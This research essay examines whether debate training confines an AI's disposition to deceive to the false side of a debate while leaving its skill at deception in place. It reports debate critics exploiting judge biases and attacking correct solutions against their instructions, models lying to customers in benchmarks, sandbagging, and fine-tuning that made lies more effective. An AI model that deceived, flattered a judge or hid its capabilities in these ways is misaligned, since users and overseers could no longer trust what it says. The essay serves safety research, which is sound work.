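# Gating the disposition to deceive versus the capability to deceive in debate-trained models

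## How debate training makes one model argue true and false answers

Debate is a method for training AI systems, chiefly language models, in which two copies of a model argue about a question in front of a judge, and training rewards the copy that persuades the judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) to address a problem with human feedback, which requires a grader who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Once a model knows more than its grader, grades are no longer a reliable measure of truth, and the model can earn high marks with answers that merely look right. Research on ways around this problem is called scalable oversight. Debate relies on the idea that a judge who cannot assess an answer may still be able to assess an argument about it, because the opponent has both the knowledge and the incentive to point out the flaw.

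In several experiments, one of the two copies of the model must defend a wrong answer. Because both copies are the same network, training rewards that network for both honest and misleading arguments. Anyone who hopes to use such a model needs to know what happens to the misleading behavior after training ends.

### The game and its central claim

In the simplest version, both agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so one agent's win is the other's loss. Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska, Bob says Bali, and the judge leans toward Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that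 an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of argument to a statement the judge can assess, and leaves out other considerations such as beaches and temperatures.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Counting primes shows why one might believe it. Suppose the question is how many primes there are below some enormous number, and Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the two half-counts is wrong too, and Bob names it. Alice must then split that half, which gives her another false count to defend, and Bob again names the faulty part. If the enormous number has n binary digits, the range holds about 2^n candidates, but this process narrows the dispute to one candidate in about n rounds. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that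 candidate is prime.

Irving and colleagues generalise this with complexity theory. A judge limited to polynomial time (roughly, one whose work grows only modestly with the size of the problem) can solve problems in NP by checking a single agent's answers. The same judge can solve any problem in PSPACE, a class most theorists believe is far larger, by judging a debate between optimal players. They offer this only as an analogy, and whether the central claim holds for human judges and ordinary language is an empirical question.

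If it does hold, honesty should follow from the incentives. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. If the agents debate each question twice, swapping who speaks first, the game is symmetric, and an equilibrium strategy must win at least half the time against every opponent. Lying cannot do that, because an opponent who tells the truth and refutes the lie will win more than half the time. The hope is therefore that at every equilibrium both agents try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

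Irving and colleagues name some of the gaps between this argument and a trained model. Real training reaches approximate equilibria at best. It might also cycle, with both agents becoming honest and losing the ability to expose a lie, after which one returns to lying and wins for a while. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) add in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a correct verdict does not determine which true claims the debaters present or how they frame them. In their formal model, a debater can slant its reports slightly in every round, still win, and pass the judge a growing amount of information about an unrelated matter. So even the hoped-for equilibrium would constrain the verdict more tightly than it constrains the debaters' other effects on the judge.

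### One network in both roles

The argument needs opponents of about equal strength, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob could not refute. Irving and colleagues get this equality through self-play, the technique behind the strongest Go programs. One network plays both sides of the game and learns from both, so the two debaters share their weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

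Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe a full training run of this kind at Google DeepMind. One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class wrote solutions to mathematics problems in the role of Alice and criticised them in the role of Bob. A smaller model, which training left unchanged, acted as judge and voted eight times on each exchange. If a fraction r of the votes went to Alice, Alice received a reward of r and Bob 1 − r. Each batch of training data contained attempts at both roles, and both kinds fed into the same update. In the most basic form of reinforcement learning such an update looks like this:

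change in θ ∝ r · ∇ log π(Alice's text | Alice's prompt) + (1 − r) · ∇ log π(Bob's text | Bob's prompt)

Here θ stands for the weights, π for the probability that the network gives to a text after a given prompt, and ∇ for the direction in which the weights must move to raise that probability. Practical algorithms subtract a baseline from the rewards and add other refinements, but they still train a single θ, with no part assigned to Alice or Bob in advance. Only the prompt, including whatever the opponent has already written, distinguishes the roles, so any difference between the network's behavior as Alice and as Bob comes from how it reacts to the prompt.

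Kenton, Janzer and colleagues note that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning, and that separate networks would double the memory needed. The evidence also conflicts on how much the second role needs to learn, if anything. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) simulated training by optimising over repeated samples from fixed models. It found that improving the proposer against an unchanging critic worked as well as improving both, within the margin of error. If that held in real training, a developer could train the network only as the proposer. In the DeepMind runs, however, debate with a frozen critic did no better than training with no critic. That result is probably stronger evidence about real training because it comes from actual weight updates, though the runs were preliminary.

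### One question through a training step

The conflict between the roles is clearest under side assignment, where the experimenter tells each debater which answer to defend, whether or not it is true. The debater assigned the incorrect answer is on the false side, and its opponent is on the honest side. Radhakrishnan trained a version of Claude 2 this way (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, 2023), and Arnesen, Rein and Michael did the same with a small Llama model (*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, 2024). Both studies used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts that the debaters could read but the judge could not.

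One of these questions is why the family in a short story is travelling together. The two possible answers are that they are missionaries who want to colonise new planets and that they want to make money. Suppose the first is correct. The training program fills in one template twice, producing two prompts with the same story, question and goal of persuading the judge, but a different answer to defend. In their version of the prompt, Arnesen and colleagues tell the model that the question has a single correct answer but not which one it is, which the model can try to work out from the story.

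In Radhakrishnan's set-up, the network then writes one argument from each prompt, without access to the other argument. The judge reads both and gives each answer a raw score (logit). If the missionaries get 2.0 and the money gets 0.5, the judge is about 82% confident in the missionaries. Each argument's reward is its own answer's score minus the other's, so the honest argument receives +1.5 and the false one −1.5. The update makes the network more likely to write the first argument when given the first prompt again, and less likely to write the second argument when given the second prompt. If the judge had favored the money, the signs would have been reversed and the update would have reinforced the misleading argument. The correct answer is never part of the debater's reward. In some runs Radhakrishnan trained the judge on correct answers, but this affected the debater only through the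 judge's scores.

One might suppose that the false side, which loses more often than it wins, simply learns to argue badly. The procedure of Arnesen and colleagues shows why it need not. They trained on pairs of speeches in defence of the same answer, and scored each speech by the confidence r that the judge would have in that answer at the end of the debate. The training target for preferring speech 0 to speech 1 was

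P = σ(7r₀ − 7r₁), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose one speech for the money answer leaves the judge 30% convinced and another leaves the judge 20% convinced. Both lose. The target still puts a probability of about 67% on the first, and the network learns whatever made the false answer a little less implausible. Each of two training iterations added 7,512 such pairs, drawn from both sides of 1,252 questions, so half of them taught the defence of a wrong answer. (The judge nonetheless became somewhat more accurate as the debaters improved.)

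A debater defending a false answer may sincerely believe it. Deception means saying what one takes to be false or misleading so that the listener comes to believe it, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) criticises earlier experiments for equating lying with defending an incorrect statement. When Arnesen and colleagues let their model choose which answer to defend, before any self-play, it chose the correct one 66% of the time. If those choices reflect what the model took to be true, then on about a third of the questions the debater assigned the correct answer had to argue against its own view. This estimate is rough because the model had been trained to defend answers, not to pick them, but it suggests that a good share of the false-side data contained sincere mistakes rather than deception.

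### Who chooses the answer

Assigning answers guarantees a disagreement and makes it easy to count how often the true answer wins. Irving and colleagues also did this in their one experiment, where a judge had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels that an honest player and a liar revealed in turn. Debate raised the judge's accuracy to 88.9%, from 59.4% with random pixels. They fixed the roles to measure whether honest play wins, because if an honest player beats every liar, an agent trained to play optimally should become honest. A search algorithm chose both players' moves, so no network learned to lie.

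For training, Irving and colleagues wanted the agents to choose their own answers, and both could choose the same one, so that neither has to lie. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tests a halfway version, called open debate, on existing models with no debate training. One debater argues for the answer it would have given if asked directly, and the other must oppose it, so the second debater argues the false side whenever the first is right.

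In the third arrangement, a proposer writes its own answer and a critic comments on it. Whether the critic has to argue for something false depends largely on how it is rewarded. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the critic agree or disagree, and both debaters can win, so neither has to defend a position it believes is false. They too ran the protocol without training. The DeepMind critic received 1 − r whatever the quality of the solution. When the solution was correct, it could gain only by persuading the judge of an error that was not there, so the reward put it on the false side even though nobody had assigned it a false answer. Early in training the critic frequently conceded, but by the end it rarely did. It then behaved the same way under the "Honest Broker" prompt, which instructed it to confirm correct solutions, as under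 a prompt that asked for the strongest case against the solution.

Most of the debate setup is dropped in deployment. Irving and colleagues observe that at test time one can stop once the agents have stated their answers, and in a proposer-critic system the user would likewise receive only the proposer's solution. Training on assigned answers never rewards the choice of an answer, so a developer would have to run the debate and take the judge's verdict, or use such verdicts to train a model that answers directly. When the debate-trained network does answer a user itself, its prompt contains no opponent, judge or side to defend. The cues that distinguished the two roles during training are gone, but both roles shaped the network's weights. This leaves open whether the disposition to lie or the capability to lie stays confined to the false side.

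## The difference between being disposed to deceive and being able to

A chatbot that lies often but clumsily has a strong disposition to deceive but little capability. A model that could fool almost anyone, but lies only when a novelist asks it for a con man's dialogue, has great capability but a weak disposition. A gate is anything that makes a behavior or skill available in one context but not in others. The test of whether a gate works depends on whether it is meant to restrict the disposition or the capability, so both need definitions that an experiment could use.

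### Two definitions and two kinds of test

Let c be a kind of context, such as "a user asks a factual question" or "a debater defends an assigned answer before a judge". A context includes the listener as well as the prompt. The disposition to deceive in c is how often the model deceives there when nobody is trying to make it do so:

d(c) = probability that the model deceives in a situation drawn from c.

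The capability to deceive is how well the model's deception succeeds when someone gets it to do its best. Getting the most out of a model, whether by prompting or by fine-tuning, is known as elicitation, and it costs something: time, computing power, training examples. Write B for the budget. Then

s(c, B) = the highest probability of successful deception in c that any elicitation method costing at most B can produce,

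where deception succeeds if the listener comes to believe the false claim. A method that fits a small budget also fits a larger one, so s can only rise or stay level as B grows.

Let F be the false side of a debate. If training has gated the disposition, d(F) may be high, but d(c) is close to zero in every other context that matters. If training has gated the capability, s(F, B) may be high, but s(c, B) stays low in every other context, even when B is large. An ordinary chat model can already lie with some success, so a more realistic capability claim is that debate training adds nothing to s outside F.

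The claim about d concerns typical behavior, so sampling can test it. One draws situations from c, counts how often the model deceives, and calculates a confidence interval for the rate. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) ran each of eight models 49 times in a game where it could mislead other players. Three models deceived in all 49 runs, which puts the lower end of the 95% confidence interval at 93%. By the same formula, 49 runs without deception would still be compatible with a true rate of 7%, and a developer who wanted a tighter bound would need more runs.

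The claim about s is that no practical method of elicitation works. Neither sampling ordinary behavior nor a single failed attempt at elicitation can establish this. Researchers have to search for a method that works, and the claim is only as credible as the search is thorough. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) note in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* that tests through prompts alone give only a lower bound on capability. They studied eleven models trained to answer correctly only when the prompt contained a password, and recovered almost all of the hidden performance without the password by editing the models' internal activity. Success on such models is limited evidence, because the outcome depends on how well the researchers locked the model as well as on how strong the elicitation is, as *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked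 Models* (2024) points out.

The budget must also specify what the person doing the eliciting may write in the prompt. If the gate reads the prompt, anyone who can paste the debate template before an ordinary question may be able to open it with almost no effort. Such a gate could still keep d low, since ordinary users do not paste in debate templates, but it would keep s low only against people who do not know the template or cannot use it.

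### Why neither quantity stands in for the other

A model's "deception rate" means little without its context, and *Four Bridges* shows that one line of context can change the rate sharply. Four agents must spread out over four rooms. Three rooms hold food, which is worth more to an agent that does not have to share it, and one is a "death room" that costs points. Only one agent knows which room that is, and nobody tells it to deceive. Its rate of deception ranged from 6% to 100% across the eight models. When Casey and colleagues told all the agents that one of them knew the death room, without saying which, deception fell sharply in six of the eight. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal shifted the rate in only one model. So a low d(c) in one context is weak evidence about a neighboring one, even if the two look alike to the person who designed the test.

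The number also depends on what counts as deceiving. Casey and colleagues count an informed agent as deceiving if it stays silent or goes along with a plan that sends someone else into the death room. Grok 4.6 scored 100%, and 69 percentage points of that came from this category. Claude Opus 5 also scored 100%, but it proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of its runs. Under the narrower definition used here, which requires saying something false or misleading, Grok's rate would be much lower and Claude Opus 5's would hardly change.

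Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) warn in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that common tests of a model's tendencies conflate them with capability when the test situations vary in difficulty. A model may fail to lie in a complicated negotiation because it is honest, or because it did not notice that it could. They therefore write easy test items, on which a lack of ability should not decide the answer.

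Their formal model brings out another difference. For a capability, the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ the same S-shaped function as in the debate training target. More ability never hurts. For a tendency, they multiply two such curves:

P ∝ σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)).

Here θ is the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between a lower limit l and an upper limit u. The idea was tested on traits such as risk aversion, not on deception, but it fits debate well. A debater on the false side does better with a strong tendency to mislead, while for a model answering a user, the acceptable band is at the very bottom of the scale. Gating the disposition means making θ fall in a different band depending on the context. The ability to deceive needs no such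 adjustment, because being able to lie well does not make a model's honest answers worse.

Other evidence suggests that general ability is a poor guide to d. *DecepEval* (2026) compared models on tool use, coding and long tasks, under neutral prompts and under prompts that induce deception. At similar levels of coding ability, Claude models deceived more under inducement than GPT models did, and their deception rates rose further above their own neutral rates. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived at similar rates although their ability scores differed. These scores measure skill at the tasks, not skill at lying, so the comparison does not bear directly on s. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) discusses experiments in which newer language models did much better than older ones at tasks that call for misleading someone. The experimenters gave the models this goal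 in their prompts, so the results show that the models could deceive, not that they would have done so on their own.

### What the gate would have to respond to

The prompts that Arnesen and colleagues print don't mark which side is false, so the network can't simply learn to deceive when it sees such a mark. They instruct the debater to "defend the position that the answer is" a given one and to attack the opponent's position, and they describe the debater as an AI that backs every statement with evidence and logic. They never instruct it to lie. In a comparison condition without an opponent, the instructions given to the judge, not the debater, warn that the lone advocate "may lie as part of their attempt to win the game".

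A network has to work out for itself which side is false if it is to deceive only on that side. The researchers varied the prompts' wording during training to make the model less brittle, and this also makes it harder for the network to rely on one fixed phrase.

Such a gate could respond to the model's own opinion about which answer is true. If the answers the model picks when free to choose reflect that opinion, it is wrong on about a third of the questions. On those questions, a gate that followed the model's opinion perfectly would open when the model defended a true answer and stay shut when it defended a false one.

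To find out whether a model's disposition to deceive is active, researchers need to know what the model believes, which an answer key doesn't show. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) put 300 moral dilemmas and other contested questions to four models, five times each, and took each model's most frequent answer as its view. They then reworded the questions and dropped every one on which any model changed its answer, which left 145. They call the method relatively weak, and the loss of more than half the questions gives an idea of how unstable such views are.

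### Three rules that fit the same debates

Suppose that a network has learned to argue well for whichever answer it receives. At least three rules could produce that behavior:

- **Selective lying.** Lie only when assigned a false answer, and otherwise be honest.
- **Advocacy.** Defend whatever is assigned, true or not.
- **Judge-pleasing.** Say whatever the judge will accept.

In the travelling family example, we again assume that the missionary answer is true. Given the money answer, a network that follows selective lying compares it with the story, identifies it as false, and makes a misleading case for it. Under advocacy, the network makes the case without checking whether the answer is true. Under judge-pleasing, it searches for the text that will score highest, which is again a case for money because the program scores the speech by the judge's confidence in the assigned answer. Given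 the missionary answer, all three rules produce a case for missionaries. Because the judge sees the same two speeches under each rule, the rewards are also the same, and the update strengthens whichever rule produced the speeches.

The rules differ slightly on the honest side, where selective lying forbids misleading arguments for the true answer and the other rules allow them. In principle, one could use transcripts from that side to distinguish selective lying from the other rules. The reward does not reliably favor selective lying here, because it depends only on what convinces the judge.

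The rules make different predictions outside the debate, and the table lists these for three situations without a debate template. In the third, the model has written a program that failed its tests and reports to a reviewer who will not rerun them.

| Rule | Unassigned question: "Why is the family travelling?" | Leading question: "They want to make money, don't they? Explain why." | Persuadable evaluator: "Did the program pass its tests?" |
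|---|---|---|---|
| Selective lying | Gives the true answer | Corrects the user | Reports the failure |
| Advocacy | Has no side to defend, so probably gives the true answer, as earlier training taught it | Takes the suggestion as an assignment and argues for money | Reports the failure, unless the request is to make a case for the program |
| Judge-pleasing | Gives the answer the user is likeliest to accept, which is often the true one | Agrees and argues for money | Claims that the program passed |

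Real networks may follow a mixture of these rules or something else, and the second row includes "probably" because little is known about how debate training interacts with earlier training. The example still shows why a test needs several contexts. A developer who asked only unassigned questions might find almost no deception under any of the rules. Leading questions would reveal advocacy and judge-pleasing, and the persuadable evaluator would distinguish between them.

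Under the definitions, only selective lying is a gated disposition. Advocacy is gated in a sense, but its gate opens on anything resembling an assignment. The word "deception" also fits advocacy poorly, since a network that never considers whether the answer is true does not take it to be false. Judge-pleasing has no gate at all on the false side. None of the rules limits s, so the network keeps whatever skill the debates taught it, and a user who set out to elicit a convincing falsehood could draw on the same skill in each case.

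The Alignment Forum post *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* argues that very similar behavior in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it. For example, a model might exploit flaws in its reward because it wants reward for its own sake, because it wants power later and needs to survive training to get it, or because it has picked up habits that happened to score well. Training selects for the behavior and does not by itself distinguish between these causes.

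Some observations from debate fit judge-pleasing worryingly well. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit on the critic, its critiques grew much longer until it won on almost all prompts by exploiting the judge's bias towards long answers. They suspect that debate training results in exploiting the judge by default unless the designers restrict the players. The critic's attacks on correct solutions under the "Honest Broker" prompt also suggest judge-pleasing, since a pure advocate would have followed the prompt. But a habit of attacking whenever the network is the critic would explain those attacks equally well, and that habit might not appear when a user asks a question.

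Models without debate training can lean the same way. Carro and colleagues let models choose which position to defend before a judge. When the judge was described as having an outlook that conflicted with the model's own view, the models often switched to the position the judge would favor. They rarely switched when the judge was not described. However, the task was to persuade, so switching may have been a sensible strategy, and the models may not behave the same way with a user who only asks for an answer.

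### A study that separates how often models lie from how well the lies work

The clearest side-by-side measurements of disposition and capability come from outside debate. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces KnownLieBench, a set of 112 customer-service cases in eight areas such as refunds, security deposits and debt collection. The tested model plays the company's agent, and a second model plays the customer. In 64 cases, a written rule entitles the customer to something the company would rather not give. In the other 48, a refusal is correct. These cases test whether the tested model and the grader can tell a justified denial from a false one.

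Before each conversation, the researchers check what the tested model knows. They show it the policy and the customer's record, tell it that no customer is present and nothing is at stake, and ask what the customer is entitled to. They score a case for deception only if the customer is owed something and the model has said so. The models for which they report this check passed it in 89% to 100% of the cases where the customer was owed something. A false denial afterwards is therefore unlikely to be a mistake. The check covers only the entitlement, though, and a model may also invent fees or deadlines. The researchers rely on a control condition for those, in which they tell the agent simply to resolve the request accurately. Agents made false claims in at most 2.1% of control cases.

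Two further conditions bring in the conflict. In the incentive condition, a private note says that cash refunds count against the agent's record and that it should avoid them by any means available in the conversation. The note does not mention lying. In the instructed condition, the prompt orders the agent to deny the entitlement, offers sample lies and tells it to keep the customer's trust. Another model grades the conversations, and a lie counts only if the grader can quote the agent's own words. From this the researchers compute a deception rate, the share of cases in which the agent lies, and a success rate, the share of lies that the customer fails to detect and that also deprive the customer of what is due. (In debt collection, going undetected is enough.)

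The deception rate in the incentive condition is a fair estimate of d for that context. It ranged from zero to a little over half across 18 models. Willingness to lie can differ widely from compliance with an instruction to lie. With a distrustful customer, Gemini 2.5 Flash lied in 9% of cases under the incentive and in 88% under instruction. DeepSeek V4 Pro lied in 53% under the incentive and 86% under instruction. GPT-5.5 never lied in either condition, so its capability could not be measured from how often its lies succeeded. Estimating s for GPT-5.5 would require more elicitation than a single prompt.

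The customer's initial trust also affected the success of lies much more than their frequency. Over all 18 models, the deception rate under the incentive stayed at about 24 to 25% whether trust began low, medium or high. Among the 11 models that lied often enough for a meaningful comparison, the success rate of lies rose from about 18% with distrustful customers to 58% with trusting ones. Anyone reporting s must therefore specify the listener, which here was a simulated customer with a designed level of suspicion.

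The researchers then trained one of the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B, on conversations from the benchmark. In one version, they rewarded the outcome, either when the customer got what was owed (the honesty direction) or when the company got its way. In the other, which they call deception-graded, they based the reward on the grader's verdict on whether the agent had lied, again in both directions. They mostly fine-tuned the model on its best-scoring conversations, then tested it on cases it had not seen.

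| Fine-tuning | Deception rate, incentive condition | Success rate of lies, control condition |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward, honesty direction | 51% → 40%* | 48% → 62% |
| Outcome reward, company direction | 51% → 52% | 48% → 62% |
| Deception-graded, honesty direction | 47% → 45% | 41% → 76%* |
| Deception-graded, company direction | 47% → 52% | 41% → 77%* |

An asterisk marks a change whose 95% interval excludes zero. Honesty-directed training on outcomes made the model lie less often, with no clear change in how well the remaining lies worked. Deception-graded training left the frequency of lying about the same but made the lies far more successful, a change that tracking frequency alone would have missed. This happened even when the reward favored honesty, so the researchers attribute it to the graded conversations themselves rather than the direction of the reward.

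This is good evidence that training can change one of these quantities without clearly changing the other, but it is less clear-cut than the table suggests. The two columns come from different conditions, so the study does not show success rising and frequency staying the same in the same context. The success rates appear to rest on few lies, and the interval for the largest gain, 36 points, runs from 11 to 63. Nobody tried to elicit the model's best deception either. The success rate covers only the lies the model happened to tell, so it could rise because the model picked easier ones. The failure of company-directed training to increase lying also does not show that lying is hard to train, because there was much less to learn from in that direction. Only 10% of the original model's conversations ended the way the company wanted, while 49% ended with the customer getting what was owed.

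Debate training differs from both of these rewards. It directly rewards a debater on the false side for success, and it rewards deception itself to the extent that a misleading argument convinces the judge more than a frank admission of weakness. The reward does not cover d outside the debate, where its value depends on which rule the network has learned.

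## The view that lying can be confined to the false side, and that this is enough

A developer might hope that a debate-trained model misleads people only when a debate prompt gives it a wrong answer to defend, and that this makes the model safe everywhere else. On this view, the model can be a skilled liar as long as it has little disposition to deceive outside that role. No published author appears to defend the whole view, but its parts come from research on how training prompts affect what a model learns, a theory that treats chatbots as characters, and the everyday distinction between an advocate and a liar.

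### The case in three steps

Whenever a false argument earns a reward, the prompt contains an assigned answer and a judge to persuade, which a user's question normally lacks. But both roles share their weights, so the argument must first explain why the reward's effect should stay with such prompts. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, offers a reason for models that cheat on programming tests. If a well-behaved model cheats when prompted to, and is learning from text it has just produced itself (on-policy training), the prompt probably caused the cheating. Mallen thinks it plausible that the reward then strengthens the link between that prompt and cheating, so that the cheating disappears when the prompt does. The DeepMind debate runs were also on-policy. By the same reasoning, a normally truthful network argues that the family is travelling for money because the prompt assigned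 it that answer, and the reward strengthens its response to assignments.

The second step, which doesn't come from any particular author, is that arguing an assigned side resembles advocacy more than lying. A barrister who tells the jury that the evidence points away from her client is not lying, even if she privately disagrees, because everyone in court knows what her job is. A debate judge who knows the rules likewise knows that each debater was assigned its answer. The judge has no reason to take "they want to make money" as the debater's own testimony, so a network rewarded for saying it is practising a role that both parties understand.

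This excuse applies to a debater's conclusion and choice of emphasis, but not to its evidence. Knowing the rules does not help a judge discount an invented quotation from a story the judge cannot see, and even a barrister may not invent evidence. The excuse also requires an assignment, and the DeepMind critic had none when it disobeyed its instructions by attacking correct solutions.

The third step is that pretrained models can already deceive, so only the disposition is left to shape. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a story completed by the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had learned only to predict text. In the story, Linda asks her former colleague David for a reference, unaware that he wants the same job, and he writes a lukewarm one. Writing this requires a model to keep track of what David knows and Linda does not. If the model learned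 to do that from ordinary text, debate training would add less to its ability to mislead people.

Many developers believe that later training mostly brings out abilities a model already has, according to Marks and colleagues, who call the matter very poorly understood. In one study they cite, models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes. In another, small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch. The customer-service experiment is also evidence against a strong version of the third step, because fine-tuning there made lies far more successful. A model that can already deceive may therefore still have more to learn about deceiving.

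### What a requested falsehood implies about character

The persona selection model of Marks and colleagues gives the second step a possible mechanism. A persona is a character, with its traits, that a language model can enact. According to the theory, a model learns to simulate a great many personas while it learns to predict text. Later training then narrows down the traits of one of them, the Assistant, whom users meet. Each training example acts as evidence about what the Assistant is like. For a prompt x and a response y, the idea resembles Bayes' rule:

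P(character | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, character) · P(character).

Suppose the model initially assigns a 5% probability to the Assistant being dishonest and 95% to it being honest. It is then trained on an example containing a falsehood that nobody requested. If a dishonest character would produce that falsehood half the time and an honest one 1% of the time, the probability of dishonesty rises to about 72%. If the prompt instead requests the falsehood, for a novel or a debating exercise, an honest character might comply 80% of the time and a dishonest one 90%. The probability of dishonesty then rises from 5% to only 5.6%.

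Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to be a bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in the school play, which teaches the child to act. They also consider a model that has to keep its instructions secret. The theory predicts that rewarding the model for saying it doesn't know its instructions will make the Assistant more willing to lie. Rewarding it for saying it can't disclose them avoids this and keeps the secret equally well.

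The prediction is encouraging for debate, but less than it first appears, because a requested falsehood may still be evidence of a dishonest character, though weaker evidence than an unrequested one. With the numbers above, each requested falsehood favors the dishonest character by 9 to 8, and fifty independent examples would raise the probability of a dishonest character from 5% to about 95%. Debate training supplies thousands of examples. Those from the honest side may be evidence of an honest character, and Marks and colleagues doubt that training is quite this close to Bayesian updating. Even so, the theory implies that false-side training is harmless only if an honest character would write the same speeches about as readily as a dishonest one. That is plausible when a speech makes a selective but accurate case, but not when it invents a quotation.

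Marks and colleagues are also unsure how much of a model's behavior the persona explains. The possibilities range from a neutral engine that runs the Assistant as a simulation to a network that has goals of its own and only plays the Assistant. They also describe an intermediate case, in which a simple "router" learns which persona to present. If such a network were trained to keep users engaged, it could switch to whichever character holds a user's attention, even if no character wants to hold it. A debate-trained network could similarly persuade judges by presenting a character who sincerely believes the assigned answer. No character would then be lying, so inspecting the Assistant's honesty would not reveal the problem.

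One of their experiments bears directly on whether traits stay in one role. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user flips a coin to choose between a task the model prefers and a harmful one, and had the model continue the user's words. The model gave 88% probability to the side of the coin that led to the preferred task and 1% to the other. Over many variants, the base model was typically near 50%. So the Assistant's preferences affected text the model wrote in the user's voice. If traits can carry over from the Assistant to another role, a developer can't assume that a trait learned as the false debater will stay in that role.

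### Inoculation prompting

In inoculation prompting, a technique published in October 2025, the developer requests an unwanted behavior during training so that the model does not show it when nobody asks. The developer keeps the flawed training responses, adds the request to the prompts, and removes it after training. If the prompt already makes the model produce responses like those in the training data, training has little left to change, so the model is under less pressure to adopt the behavior everywhere.

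Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, first tried the technique on harmless traits. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics problems, half in Spanish and half in French. When asked unrelated questions in English, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish half of the data, the model never answered in Spanish without that instruction. In another test, on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, all the training answers were in capitalised Spanish and the aim was to teach only the capitals. With a system prompt asking for concise answers, the same kind of instruction raised the share of capitalised English answers from 2% to 75%. With a plainer system prompt, the share rose only from 1% to 35%.

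They then studied emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. The single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced the broader misbehavior in three different settings. A similarly worded prompt that left out the fault did not help. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three models of 6.9 billion parameters. The narrow fault is harder to remove. Tan and colleagues' models still wrote insecure code without the prompt, perhaps because the prompt described malice in general and not the code.

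In a separate paper with the same main title, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, asked whether a model could still learn something useful from such data. They used four tasks:

- **Programming.** Every training solution cheated by hard-coding the answer to a visible test. The added prompts included "Your code should only work on the provided test case".
- **Restaurant reviews.** In the data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high scores. The prompts told the model about this pattern, which was reversed in the test.
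- **Arithmetic.** The user proposed an answer, always a correct one, and the model learned to agree. The prompts told it to treat the user's answer as correct.
- **Online arguments.** The replies were persuasive but abusive. The prompts asked for mean or harassing replies.

In all four, suitable prompts reduced the unwanted behavior and largely preserved the useful skill. With two of the four programming prompts, a model trained entirely on cheating solutions wrote more correct programs than it had before training.

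Wichers and colleagues also explain which prompts should work. Let R be the level of the unwanted trait that the training data reward, and E the level that the inoculation prompt elicits from the model before training. Their simplified theory predicts

change in the trait under ordinary prompts = k(R − E),

where k measures how far a change learned under one prompt carries over to others. In a small test of the theory, k was close to 1. Suppose that 80% of the training responses mislead and the untrained model never does. Without inoculation, the predicted rise is about 80 percentage points. If the added prompt already makes the untrained model mislead 70% of the time, the predicted rise is about 10. In the four cases where they could compare prompts, those that elicited more of the behavior generally did inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90.

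The prompt's wording can matter a great deal. In the arithmetic task, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". A model that agrees less with the user's errors may still not be honest. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that on a rebuilt version of this task, inoculation rarely led models to correct the user's false claim.

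### Whether a side assignment works as an inoculation prompt

A side assignment like that of Arnesen and colleagues is a request to defend an answer, not to lie. A fairly honest model may respond with a weak but truthful case, which makes E low. If the judge finds misleading cases more convincing, R is higher, and the theory predicts that part of the difference will leak.

In the arithmetic task, Wichers and colleagues tried a prompt that asked the model to praise the user, but it failed. After training, the model praised users less but still agreed with their mistakes, so the prompt had inoculated only against the behaviour it described. By analogy, an instruction to defend an answer should inoculate against one-sidedness but leave fabrication largely untouched, which suggests that fabrication would spread beyond the false side. Marks and colleagues mention a similar case in which Claude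 Opus 4.6, told to maximise the profits of a simulated business, lied in negotiations, although the task as they describe it did not ask for lying.

Mallen's argument is the best reply to this. Wichers and colleagues trained on fixed examples, where the prompt had not caused the behavior and so had to describe it precisely. In on-policy training a vaguer prompt may be enough, because a debater that invents a quotation probably does so only because no real one supports its assigned answer. But this fails if the debater also invents quotations when defending true answers, because the reward then ties invention to debating in general. Ordinary users might still never encounter the behavior, but it would no longer be confined to the false side.

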